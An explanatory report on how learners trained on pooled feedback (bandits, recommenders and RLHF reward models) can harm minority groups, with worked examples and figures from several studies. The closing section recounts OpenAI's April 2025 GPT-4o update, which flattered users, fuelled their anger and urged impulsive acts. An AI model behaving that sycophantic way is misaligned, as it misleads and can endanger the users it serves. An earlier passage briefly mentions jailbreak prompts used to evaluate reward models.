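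The study also covered mostly recall questions, and Schmucker and colleagues think effects may vary more for questions that test deeper understanding. Nearly all the characteristics they used came from students' activity in the system. For example, a reversal between native and non-native speakers could have gone undetected unless it also showed up in something like response time.

A smaller experiment did find reversals, with students of high and low prior knowledge benefiting from different content. In *A Bandit You Can Trust*, Prihar, Sales and Heffernan (2023) ran a contextual bandit for three months with 3,602 students on ASSISTments, the platform whose data Li and colleagues used in their simulations. Overall, the algorithm improved learning only slightly compared with random assignment.

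The two studies may be compatible. Schmucker and colleagues tested each kind of help on each question separately. Prihar and colleagues used one model for all content and described each item by its features. This second approach can combine data from many problems to detect a general pattern, such as weaker students benefiting more from one type of content, even if it is too faint to see in any single problem.

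### Where a pooled learner is likelier to do harm

None of these studies reports how often pooled learners harm minorities. Such harm must be less common than sign changes, because it also requires the majority's share of the feedback to exceed the break-even share. When it doesn't, the learner leaves the minority on the status quo, as in the heparin example when the mix of patients is the same as in the trial.

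An option that helps on average is more likely to harm a given group when its average benefit is small compared with how much its effect varies between groups. Suppose the effects on different groups follow a bell curve. If the average benefit is twice the standard deviation, the option harms about 2% of groups. If the two are equal, it harms about 16%, and if the average is half the standard deviation, it harms about 31%. But a small average benefit doesn't by itself suggest harm, because some options, such as a slightly different shade of button on a website, may have almost no effect on anyone.

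Drugs and other interventions with side effects are another likely source, because people who have little to gain can still suffer the side effects. Suppose a drug prevents one fifth of deaths from a disease but kills one patient in 100. It helps patients whose risk of dying without it is above 5% and harms those whose risk is lower. Per 100 people, it saves a net three lives in a group with a 20% risk and causes a net 0.6 deaths in a group with a 2% risk. If the high-risk group makes up more than about 17% of patients, the drug saves lives on average, so a pooled learner would give it to everyone even if most patients were in the low-risk group.

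The people at lowest risk aren't necessarily the ones harmed. In RECOVERY, the possible harm was in the group with the lowest death rate, but in the heparin trials it was in the sickest patients.

Reversals should be more common in recommendation systems, where people's tastes often conflict. A news site that fills its top slot with sport pleases some readers but serves others worse. The loss to each reader is usually much smaller than in medicine, but a pooled learner can repeat it at every visit.

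Medical trials probably understate how often a treatment would harm some people in an unscreened population, because doctors keep some of those people out. Of the 11,303 patients who joined RECOVERY, Horby and colleagues excluded 1,707 from the dexamethasone comparison because the patients' doctors thought they either definitely needed the drug or definitely shouldn't have it. The heparin researchers turned away 729 people who had a risk factor for bleeding. A pooled learner that serves everyone who arrives lacks this safeguard unless someone adds it.

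## Does telling the learner who belongs to which group prevent the harm?

A learner that is given each person's group can treat the groups differently, as doctors could with dexamethasone. In the running example, this prevents almost all the harm. It works less well when a group is small or when people belong to several groups. It fails completely if the learner can't act on the information, or if its model can't represent an effect that differs between groups.

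### A separate learner for each group

The simplest way to use group membership is to run two learners, one for the majority and one for the minority, and never combine their data. The minority's learner compares a success rate of 0.50 under A with 0.30 under B, so it settles on A. The Lai–Robbins formula gives the number of times it must try B along the way:

ln(200,000) / KL(0.30, 0.50) = 12.2 / 0.0823 ≈ 150

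When each group has its own learner, about 150 of the 200,000 minority members get B over a million rounds, compared with about 199,000 under a good pooled learner. Extra failures fall from about 39,800 to about 30. The majority's learner tries A about 670 times, which loses 67 successes. Together, the two learners achieve about 40,000 more successes than the pooled learner.

Separate learners for each group also learn faster, even though each has less data. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting the pooled difference of 0.04 takes about 625 observations. Within the groups, detecting the difference of 0.10 takes about 100 and detecting the difference of 0.20 takes about 25.

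A learner takes longer to detect a milder harm. If B lowered the minority's success rate only to 0.45, the minority's learner would try B about 2,400 times, causing about 120 extra failures. That is four times as many extra failures as before, even though B harms each person who gets it only a quarter as much. A pooled learner would still cause nearly 10,000 extra failures.

### When one choice must serve everyone

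Separate learners help only if different people can get different options. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital with three models for predicting which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The hospital can try all three for a while, but it wants to end up with one for operational and legal reasons.

Suppose A and B in the running example were two such models. If the hospital knew each patient's group, it could discover that B is worse for the minority, but it would still have to choose one model for everyone. If its goal were average success, it would choose B.

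Group data can change that choice only if the learner's goal changes too. Kher and colleagues propose a learner that scores each model by its accuracy, minus its cost, minus λ times a fairness gap. The gap is the difference between the groups in how often the model makes a positive prediction, and the operator sets the weight λ. The learner records each person's group to estimate the gap, but doesn't use it to choose that person's model.

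### Models that assume the same effect for everyone

A learner can receive group membership, be free to personalise, and still behave like a pooled learner. This happens if its model has only one number for the effect of B:

predicted success = base rate + (effect of B, if the person gets B) + (effect of minority membership, if the person belongs to the minority)

Suppose someone fits this model to data in which half of each group got each option. The best fit is:

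| | Majority, A | Majority, B | Minority, A | Minority, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Model's prediction | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The model correctly estimates that minority members succeed less often overall in these data, but it attributes this to group membership when B is the cause. It estimates B's effect as +0.04 for everyone, the same average difference that a pooled learner finds, so it recommends B to everyone. More data would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't change the recommendation.

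The remedy is an interaction term, an extra effect of B that applies only to the minority. The model then has four parameters for four success rates and can fit them exactly. Some contextual bandits include such terms automatically because they fit separate coefficients for each option. For example, *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) models dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner, with six separate coefficients for each of three dose levels.

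Even a model with these terms can miss harm to people who have a combination of characteristics. Suppose two unrelated characteristics each occur in 10% of people. B raises the success rate by 0.10 for everyone except the 1% who have both, for whom it lowers the rate by 0.20. A model that lets B's effect depend on each characteristic separately, but not on the combination, would estimate that B raises the success rate of people with both by about 0.04. One could add a term for every combination, but each term would then be estimated from fewer people.

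### Why small groups pay more

In the running example, the minority's learner must try B about the same number of times to find out that it is harmful, whatever the size of the minority. A smaller minority therefore has to use a larger share of its members for these trials.

| Minority members who arrive | Number who get B | Share who get B |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 150 | 0.07% |
| 20,000 | 120 | 0.6% |
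| 2,000 | 90 | 5% |
| 200 | 60 | 32% |

The long-run formula is least reliable in the last row, but Li and colleagues' simulations with about 25 minority students showed the same difficulty.

Ling and Ziani prove that no algorithm can avoid this cost entirely. For any algorithm, and any group that makes up a share α of arrivals, there is a problem in which the group's regret over T rounds is at least

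(V / 16e) × √(αT)

where V is the highest possible reward from one item and e is about 2.718.

The proof uses two situations. In both, one item succeeds half the time with members of the group. A second item succeeds slightly more often than that in one situation and slightly less often in the other. Only group members who get the second item provide evidence about which situation holds, and there are at most about αT of them. If the difference is small enough, on the order of 1/√(αT), this is too little evidence to tell the situations apart reliably, so any algorithm must often choose the wrong item in at least one of them.

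A smaller group has a lower minimum total, but fewer people share it. The minimum per member is proportional to 1/√(αT), so it is ten times higher for a group one hundredth the size. The totals are small, about ten successes for a group of 200,000 people and one for a group of 2,000. The theorem matters mainly because it applies to every algorithm, including those that use other groups' data.

The learner that Kher and colleagues propose chooses one model for everyone, but it has a similar problem. If it tries a model n times and the smallest group's share is π, only about πn of those tries provide data on how the model treats that group. Their upper bound on regret therefore includes a term proportional to λ/√π, which is about 3.5 times as large when π is 4% as when it is 50%.

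Kher and colleagues also ran simulations with seven data sets, each for 50,000 rounds and 10,000 runs. These results for Thompson sampling are from simulations in which only the fairness gap counted:

| Data set | Smallest group's share | Average regret per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 39.2% | 0.18 |
| Biographies | 46.1% | 2.11 |
| Income, two racial groups | 14.6% | 2.42 |
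| Income, five racial groups | 3.6% | 1.50 |

Regret doesn't rise steadily as the smallest group shrinks, but the data sets also differ in their models, tasks and number of groups. Simulations that vary only the group's share are a better test. Kher and colleagues also ran simulations with smaller shares, and report that Thompson sampling still had the lowest regret at most values of λ. This supports choosing Thompson sampling, but its regret could still be higher when the share is small.

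### People who belong to several groups

Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. If a million people arrive, the average combination has fewer than 1,000 people, and many have far fewer. Ling and Ziani compare three ways of handling such small groups, all based on UCB.

Intersection-fitting runs a separate learner for every combination of characteristics. Each combination's regret is certain to grow more slowly than its number of arrivals, so everyone eventually gets what suits people with the same characteristics. But the guarantee for a group is weaker the more combinations the group contains, because the learners share no data.

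The other two algorithms keep one set of records for each group and one for the whole population, so ten groups need eleven sets instead of up to 1,024. When a person arrives, Inner–Outer UCB makes a list of the items with the highest indices in each of that person's groups, then recommends the list with the highest average index. Group–Item UCB scores each item by its highest index in any of the person's groups, so it can recommend a combination of items from different groups. Both algorithms update only the records they used to make the recommendation. If the platform shows one item at a time, the two are identical.

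Pooling by group can reproduce the original problem on a smaller scale. In an example that Ling and Ziani construct, there are two overlapping groups, which one can think of as science-fiction readers and history readers:

| | Share of people | Value of item X | Value of item Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction only | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| History only | 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

Item X is worthless to people who read both genres. But they are a small minority of science-fiction readers, so X's average in science-fiction readers' records stays at or above 8/9. Item Y never averages more than 0.6 in any group's records. The algorithm therefore shows X to nearly everyone who reads both, however long it runs. Over a million rounds, history readers, who include the people who read both, lose about 50,000 in total value as a result. The algorithm is told which groups each person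 belongs to, but it keeps no separate record for people who belong to both.

Ling and Ziani tested the algorithms in two simulations. The first used the real membership patterns of eight book clubs on Goodreads, a book-review site. The readers' tastes were artificial, with each person's taste being the average of their clubs' tastes. The second used real ratings from BoardGameGeek, a site for board-game players, who fell into nine overlapping groups according to the themes they liked. Its tastes didn't have to follow from group membership in any particular way. The table shows the average regret per combination of groups, with a catalogue of 15 items:

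| Learner | Goodreads, 1 item shown | Goodreads, 5 items shown | BoardGameGeek, 1 item shown | BoardGameGeek, 5 items shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind UCB | 728 | 2,250 | 89,000 | 213,000 |
| Intersection-fitting | 514 | 615 | 37,000 | 34,000 |
| Inner–Outer UCB | 44 | 1,097 | 61,000 | 80,000 |
| Group–Item UCB | 44 | 13 | 61,000 | 74,000 |

The Goodreads simulations ran for 200,000 rounds and the BoardGameGeek simulations for 10 million, so only figures in the same column are comparable. Group–Item UCB did best on Goodreads because data from one club was informative about members of several clubs. Intersection-fitting did best on BoardGameGeek. With a larger catalogue of 72 games and one game shown at a time, the pooling algorithms did slightly worse than the group-blind learner, averaging 317,000 regret compared with 306,000.

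Both simulations favour the method that won. Ling and Ziani built the Goodreads tastes from the clubs' tastes, which is what pooling needs. For BoardGameGeek, they removed games that almost everyone liked. They also treated the average rating within each combination as its true taste, even if very few people had rated the game. Some differences between combinations may therefore be chance, but in the simulation a learner could use them as if they were real. A practical system could start with group-level records and switch to separate ones once a combination had enough data, an approach Ling and Ziani suggest as future work.

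### How the majority's data can help or hurt

In all these examples, shared data caused harm because the options affected people differently. Raghavan and colleagues show that a majority's data can make a minority worse off even when each option works equally well for everyone and the learner knows who belongs to which group.

The example is a navigation service that sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Within the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and 5% can reach either. Only one driver in 400 therefore has a choice, and only those drivers can have any regret. The better bridge has an average reward of 0.5 and the other 0.5 − 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With a million rounds, the average rewards differ by 0.001.

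The service uses LinUCB, a version of UCB for contextual problems. In this example, it works like UCB1. The two bridges are so similar that their uncertainty terms usually determine which has the higher index.

With the whole population, about 950,000 drivers use the top bridge because they have no alternative, and about 47,500 use the bottom one for the same reason. The uncertainty term is about 0.008 for the top bridge and 0.034 for the bottom one. LinUCB therefore sends nearly every driver who has a choice over the bottom bridge. If the service has only minority drivers, the bottom bridge still gets 47,500 trips, but the top one gets at most 2,500. The top bridge is now the more uncertain one, so drivers who have a choice go there. This is how the minority's regret grows in each case:

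| | Top bridge is better | Bottom bridge is better |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB serves only the minority | Stays below a constant | Grows like √T |
| LinUCB serves everyone | Grows like √T | Stays below a constant |

The majority's data raises the minority's regret from a constant to the order of √T if the top bridge is better, and lowers it from the order of √T to a constant in the mirror case.

In a million rounds, about 2,500 drivers have a choice, and each wrong choice adds 0.001 to regret. The minority's total regret therefore can't be much more than 2.5, compared with about 39,800 for a pooled learner in the running example.

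Raghavan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can use the majority's data only when it helps. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has a minority regret of order √T on average, including algorithms that ignore the majority. The difference between the bridges shrinks as T grows, so even T observations are never enough to tell reliably which is better. No algorithm can therefore always come close to the better of the two LinUCB results.

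The problem almost disappears when the data are more varied. Raghavan and colleagues add a small amount of random noise to the features of every option in every round. The learner then gains information about all the unknown quantities from each choice, whereas a trip over one bridge reveals nothing about the other. A greedy learner that updates in batches now collects enough information to simulate the data any other algorithm would have collected. Its minority regret is close to the lowest that any algorithm could achieve, whether that algorithm served everyone or only the minority. The gap is at most a factor that grows like a power of log T, plus a small extra term.

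This result assumes that the learner's model is correct and that the same coefficients apply to both groups. Varied data would not help a model that has no term for B's effect on the minority.

Baek and Farias object that the two-bridge example is "somewhat pathological", because the difference between the bridges depends on how long the learner will run. If the difference is fixed, a learner that runs for long enough finds the better bridge. Each bridge is the only option for some drivers, so the learner gets plenty of data on both without any regret. In the long run, the majority can then only help the minority.

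How long this takes depends on the difference. If it stayed at 0.001, the uncertainty terms would become small enough after roughly a billion rounds, when about 2.5 million drivers would have had a choice. A service with fewer users would never reach the long run that Baek and Farias describe. Still, their argument shows that the majority's data don't cause permanent harm here, whereas they do with a pooled learner, which correctly estimates the wrong average.

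### Who bears the cost of exploring

Even when sharing data benefits the groups as a whole, one group may do most of the exploring. Baek and Farias study groups that share some options but not others, where each option has the same average reward for every group that can use it. They prove that if a learner minimises total regret in the long run, the group whose best option has the lowest average reward gains nothing from the other groups' data.

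Suppose the running example also has an option C that succeeds 40% of the time for everyone, and the learner pools both groups' data on C. The best alternative succeeds 60% of the time for the majority and 50% for the minority, so trying C lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points for a majority member but only 10 for a minority member. The learner therefore gives up the fewest expected successes while learning about C if it tries C only on the minority.

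UCB does this without explicit instruction. C's index rises slowly while nobody tries it. When it passes the minority's best index, at about 0.50, a minority member gets C, and the extra data bring the index down again. The index hardly ever reaches 0.60, the level at which a majority member would get C. If the groups learned separately, the majority would try C about 170 times and the minority about 600 times. With shared data, the minority still tries it 600 to 700 times, while the majority almost never does.

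Baek and Farias simulated a similar problem with 3,000 rounds. The group with the better alternative had almost no further regret after about 200 rounds. They also tested PF-UCB, an algorithm that divides the exploration more fairly. It maximises the product of the groups' reductions in regret, each measured against the regret that group would have if it learned alone. PF-UCB made total regret only 4.7% higher.

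They also applied this approach to a data set of 5,700 warfarin patients from nine countries. The table shows each racial group's long-run regret, as a multiple of the logarithm of the number of rounds:

| | Each group learns alone | Lowest total regret | Fairer division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Group 2 | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Group 3 | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All groups | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

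When the goal was the lowest total regret, sharing data removed more than 90% of the regret for groups 1 and 2 but less than 10% for group 3. The fairer division raised group 3's saving from 7.6 to 24.6 and increased total regret by only 1%. Baek and Farias calculated these figures from a model they had fitted to the data, and they assumed that the model was correct. No patients were treated this way.

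Fairness reduced the savings from sharing data by more in some of the artificial problems. With three groups and randomly assigned options, the fairer division reduced the total savings by a median of 7%. In problems designed to be harder, in which one group could use every option, it reduced them by 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty.

Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead try to minimize the highest regret of any group. Their algorithm, Col-UCB, first identifies the options that could still be best for at least one group. In each round, it then calculates how to divide tries of these options among the groups while limiting each group's estimated regret. Blanchard and Goyal prove that its worst-case result is within a factor of about log² T of the best any algorithm can achieve.

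The benefit depends on how many options the groups share. If 100 groups share all their options, the highest regret can be about one tenth of what it would be if they learned separately. If they share none, learning together doesn't help. In the running example, A and B would count as different options for each group because their success rates differ, or might differ, between groups. Col-UCB would therefore do no better than separate learners. The model also assumes that every group makes a choice in every round, so it doesn't address the problem of people from a small group arriving slowly.

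### When the learner may not use group membership

Privacy rules can prevent a learner from using the information that would protect a minority. In *Ethical Bandits*, Rombach, Liberali and Li (2025) argue that bans on sensitive data often have this effect. Their example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they say prohibits in principle the use of data such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinions.

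To measure the effect, they used data from a randomised experiment on Yahoo's front page in May 2009, which showed visitors randomly chosen news articles. They divided visitors into three groups using a variable related to age or gender. The majority made up 71% of visitors, an intermediate group 16% and the minority 12%. They then simulated several versions of Thompson sampling for 500,000 visits each, using the click rates in one part of the data. The table shows results for the last tenth of the visits, with utility measured as a rescaled click rate:

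| Learner | Majority's utility | Intermediate group's utility | Minority's utility | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use group membership | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 2,708 |
| Uses group membership to personalise | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 3,017 |
| Same article probabilities for everyone, set to help the worst-off group | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 2,622 |

Allowing the learner to use group membership more than doubled the minority's utility without reducing the majority's, and raised total clicks by 11%. The simulation has no status quo to compare against, so it doesn't show whether the blind learner left the minority worse off than before or only denied it an improvement. Rombach and colleagues also cite field experiments in e-commerce in which a ban on personal data especially hurt niche customers and sellers.

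A learner without group data may still have a proxy, a permitted characteristic correlated with group membership. Rombach and colleagues warn that proxies such as postcodes can lead to discrimination. Proxies can also protect a minority, but only if they separate the groups well enough.

Suppose the running example's population lives in two neighbourhoods. The first has a quarter of the people. The minority makes up 60% of its residents and about 7% of the second's. A learner that treats the neighbourhoods separately settles on A in the first, where the majority's share is below the break-even share, and on B in the second. Three quarters of the minority then avoid B, but one eighth of the majority miss the improvement from B. The average success rate is 0.56, compared with 0.54 for a pooled learner and 0.58 for one given everyone's group.

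If the minority made up 10% of one neighbourhood and 30% of the other, the learner would settle on B in both. Knowing the postcode would then protect nobody, even though postcode would be correlated with group membership.

Rombach and colleagues propose a compromise they call stochastic blinding, which produced the last row of the table. A separate unit within the company, such as a data protection office, knows each visitor's group and estimates what each group likes. It gives the recommender only a probability for each article, based on an ethical rule the company has chosen. The recommender picks an article at random using these probabilities, so it never receives anyone's group. The company still has to collect and process the sensitive data, so whether the method satisfies a particular law is a separate legal question.

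Blinding also prevents personalisation, because every visitor has the same chance of getting a given option. In the simulation, it raised the minority's utility from 0.46 to 0.80 but lowered the majority's from 0.98 to 0.80. In the running example, if everyone had a probability p of getting B, the minority's success rate would be 0.20p lower than under A and the majority's would be 0.10p higher. Protecting the minority would require withholding B from the majority as well.

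## Does training AI models on pooled human feedback have the same effect?

It can, although the threshold is different. Chatbot developers usually combine many people's judgements into a single score and train the model to raise it. When people only say which of two responses they prefer, the score depends mainly on how many prefer each one, and much less on how strongly. A response can then get the higher score with a bare majority, even if it seriously harms everyone else.

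### How a chatbot learns from human feedback

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which can score any response. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

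The last step is a contextual bandit problem, with the prompt as the context, the whole response as the option and the score as the reward. But the reward model usually receives no information about who made each comparison, so it is a pooled learner with respect to people. It can learn that a medical question and a joke need different responses, but not that two people asking the same question do.

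Unlike the bandit learners in earlier sections, the language model gets no new human feedback during the last step of this version. If the reward model doesn't account for a harm, further training with that model won't reveal the harm.

The usual reward model assumes that the probability of someone preferring response B to response A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If 80% of comparisons favour B, the fitted scores differ by ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39.

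Developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. The best policy under this penalty chooses each response with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose A and B were equally likely at the start. With β = 1, the trained model gives B 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of B are about a million to one, so the model almost always gives B. Mukherjee and colleagues used β = 0.05 in one of their experiments.

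### Votes instead of rewards

Suppose A and B from the running example are two ways of answering the same prompt, and each person votes for the one that works better for them on average. B's share of the votes is then s, the majority's share of the voters. B wins whenever s is above one half, regardless of how much the majority gains or the minority loses.

With a majority of 60%, a bandit learner that observes successes ends up choosing A, but a reward model fitted to votes scores B higher, because B wins the vote 60% to 40%. The reward model would still score B higher if B failed for every member of the minority.

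Voting can also prevent harm. A bandit learner may choose an option that harms most people if their total loss is smaller than the minority's total gain, but voters would reject it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, aid for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

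Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes, and that leaving out the grant benefits each of them by 1 unit but harms each low-income user by 20. A reward model fitted to votes would leave it out because most users would vote for that, even though the average loss is 3.2 units per user. A learner that observed the sizes of the gains and losses would include the grant unless more than 95% of users had high incomes.

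### More responses can change the result

Reward models score many responses, not just two. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

The count depends on where each person ranks the response, so the break-even formula works again if gains and losses are measured in places rather than in reward. Suppose there is a third response, C. The majority, 60% of people, ranks the three B, A, C, and the minority ranks them A, C, B. Switching from A to B gains one place for each majority member and loses two for each minority member. The break-even share is therefore two thirds, and A wins because the majority is smaller than that. Against the other two responses, A wins 70% of comparisons on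 average and B wins 60%.

Including C gives some information about how much the minority dislikes B. But if the minority ranked the responses A, B, C, its loss would be only one place, the threshold would return to one half and B would win. So whether the reward model protects the minority can depend on which other responses developers happened to include.

The result can also depend on whether people answer honestly. In the first version of the example, majority members could make B win by pretending to prefer C to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

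They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each response from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer a response, so someone who slightly prefers A and someone whom B would ruin each count as one vote for A.

### How noise lets some intensity through

Real people sometimes choose the response that is worse for them, and this inconsistency can help the minority. Suppose each person tries A once and B once, then votes for whichever succeeded, tossing a coin if the results are the same. In the running example, a majority member votes for B 55% of the time and a minority member 40% of the time. With a majority of 60%, B gets 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 49% of the votes, so A wins.

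This restores the original threshold of two thirds. When outcomes are 0 or 1, a person's probability of voting for B differs from one half by half the difference between that person's success rates with the two options. A loss twice as large as the gain therefore has twice the effect on the votes.

Other kinds of noise preserve less of this information. Suppose each person's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the minority's loss is always twice the majority's gain:

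| Majority's gain, in score units | Minority's loss | Majority share above which B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% |

When the stakes are small compared with the noise, people with more to lose vote more consistently, which gives them more influence. But when the stakes are large, everyone votes consistently and all votes count equally. Since nobody can vote for A more than 100% of the time, making a severe harm worse adds almost nothing to its weight.

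Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the average benefit if, roughly, hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. A conflict between groups breaks this condition. In the running example, A works equally well for everyone, while B's effect depends on the person's group.

### Detecting disagreement

An 80% vote for B, like a success rate, doesn't show whether people disagree with one another or each person's choices vary. Comparing B with many other responses gives more information, because a response that divides people wins and loses by narrower margins than its average score would predict.

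Siththaranjan and colleagues use this in distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a public data set in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model didn't receive the raters' instructions. In one version of the method, the text of the responses explained an estimated 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure for the combined data was a correct sign that the model was missing information.

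They then scored each response by the bottom end of its range, so that a response some raters strongly disliked would score badly. They tested this on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for the cautious version. The cautious version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, down from 68%.

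These results come from two sets of instructions, each covering about half the data. A minority of 2% would have much less effect on the estimated range and be harder to detect.

### Experiments with a small minority

If developers know each rater's group, they can estimate what each group wants. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how well this works when the minority supplies between 1% and 20% of the comparisons. They compared two methods that try to raise the worse-off group's score. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group. SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's comparisons to learn common features, then estimates how much each group values each feature.

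The experiments didn't include an ordinary pooled reward model, so they show what happens when data on a minority are scarce, but not how much harm pooling does.

In theory, the error of a separate reward model for one group shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, while the error of a shared model shrinks with the square root of the total. If the minority supplies 1% of the data, the shared model's error is about ten times smaller than that of the minority's separate model, ignoring constants.

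In one task, a small language model continued film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted positive ones, with some weight on brevity. In the other task, a model solved school maths problems. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. Formulas took the place of human raters. The table shows the minority's average scores:

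| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training with the true scores instead of estimates gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. On reviews, both methods got closer to 0.808 as the minority's share grew, and SharedRep always scored higher than MaxMin. SharedRep was also better for the majority, which scored 0.693 at a minority share of 1%, compared with 0.445 under MaxMin.

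The maths results are less consistent. At a minority share of 5%, MaxMin gave the majority 0.687 and the minority only 0.137, although it is meant to help whichever group is worse off. It had too little data to estimate what the minority wanted. At 15% and 20%, MaxMin served the minority better than SharedRep did. Mukherjee and colleagues say this left the majority worse off, but at 15% the majority also did slightly better under MaxMin, with 0.538 compared with 0.530.

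SharedRep's maths scores for the minority were lower when the minority made up 20% of the data than when it made up 1%, so a larger share of the data doesn't reliably improve results. In both tasks, the groups also had something in common, brevity in one and correctness in the other, which is the situation SharedRep is designed for.

### What "group" means in GRPO

Many developers now carry out the last step of training with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The "group" in this name is a batch of responses to the same prompt, not a group of people. The algorithm generates several responses, scores them and gives each one an advantage:

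advantage = (reward − batch average) / batch standard deviation

As in softmax policy gradient, training then makes above-average responses more likely.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) argues that this calculation favours dominant preferences. Its alternative, Personalized GRPO, sorts users into clusters and compares each response with the past rewards of the user's cluster. Suppose responses for one cluster have succeeded 30% of the time, and all the responses in a new batch succeed. Ordinary GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero, because none is better than the batch average. Personalized GRPO gives each an advantage of about 1.5, so the model learns from the improvement.

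Wang and colleagues also illustrate the bias with three clusters of equal size, whose responses succeed 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The average size of the advantage under GRPO is 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6, so the middle cluster has the most influence on training. Because the clusters are the same size, this bias comes from success rates rather than minority status. The personalised formula gives the same three numbers when each batch is typical of its cluster, so the example doesn't explain why the new method would do better.

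In their main test, a model received a user's profile and viewing history and predicted which of four films the user watched next:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 points |
| Personalized GRPO, random cluster labels | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

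Accuracy rose by almost four points with ten clusters, but the gap between clusters hardly changed. Another comparison in the same paper shows a smaller improvement on the four-film task, from 63.8% to 65.8%. With 50 clusters, some probably had too few users for reliable estimates.

Wang and colleagues gave the model the user's profile under every method, and they didn't vary the minority's share. Their results suggest that details of the training algorithm can affect how well a model serves different users, but the experiments didn't include a model trained on pooled feedback from people it can't tell apart.

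### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days, made the chatbot sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

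OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. These users seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good too, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

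Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over their impressions, and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Average ratings can easily miss harm to a small group, especially if the harmed users enjoy the flattery and rate it highly.

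The case fits the pattern in some ways. OpenAI gave everyone the same default personality and approved it partly because users liked it on average, but the new version put some users at risk. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default couldn't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

But there is no evidence that the update benefited a majority and harmed a separate minority. It may have been slightly bad for many of the people who liked it. OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, which suggests that the ratings did not record the harm. If so, a separate reward model for each group would have had the same fault. Also, people chose to release the update, rather than an algorithm settling on it because it was rated better.

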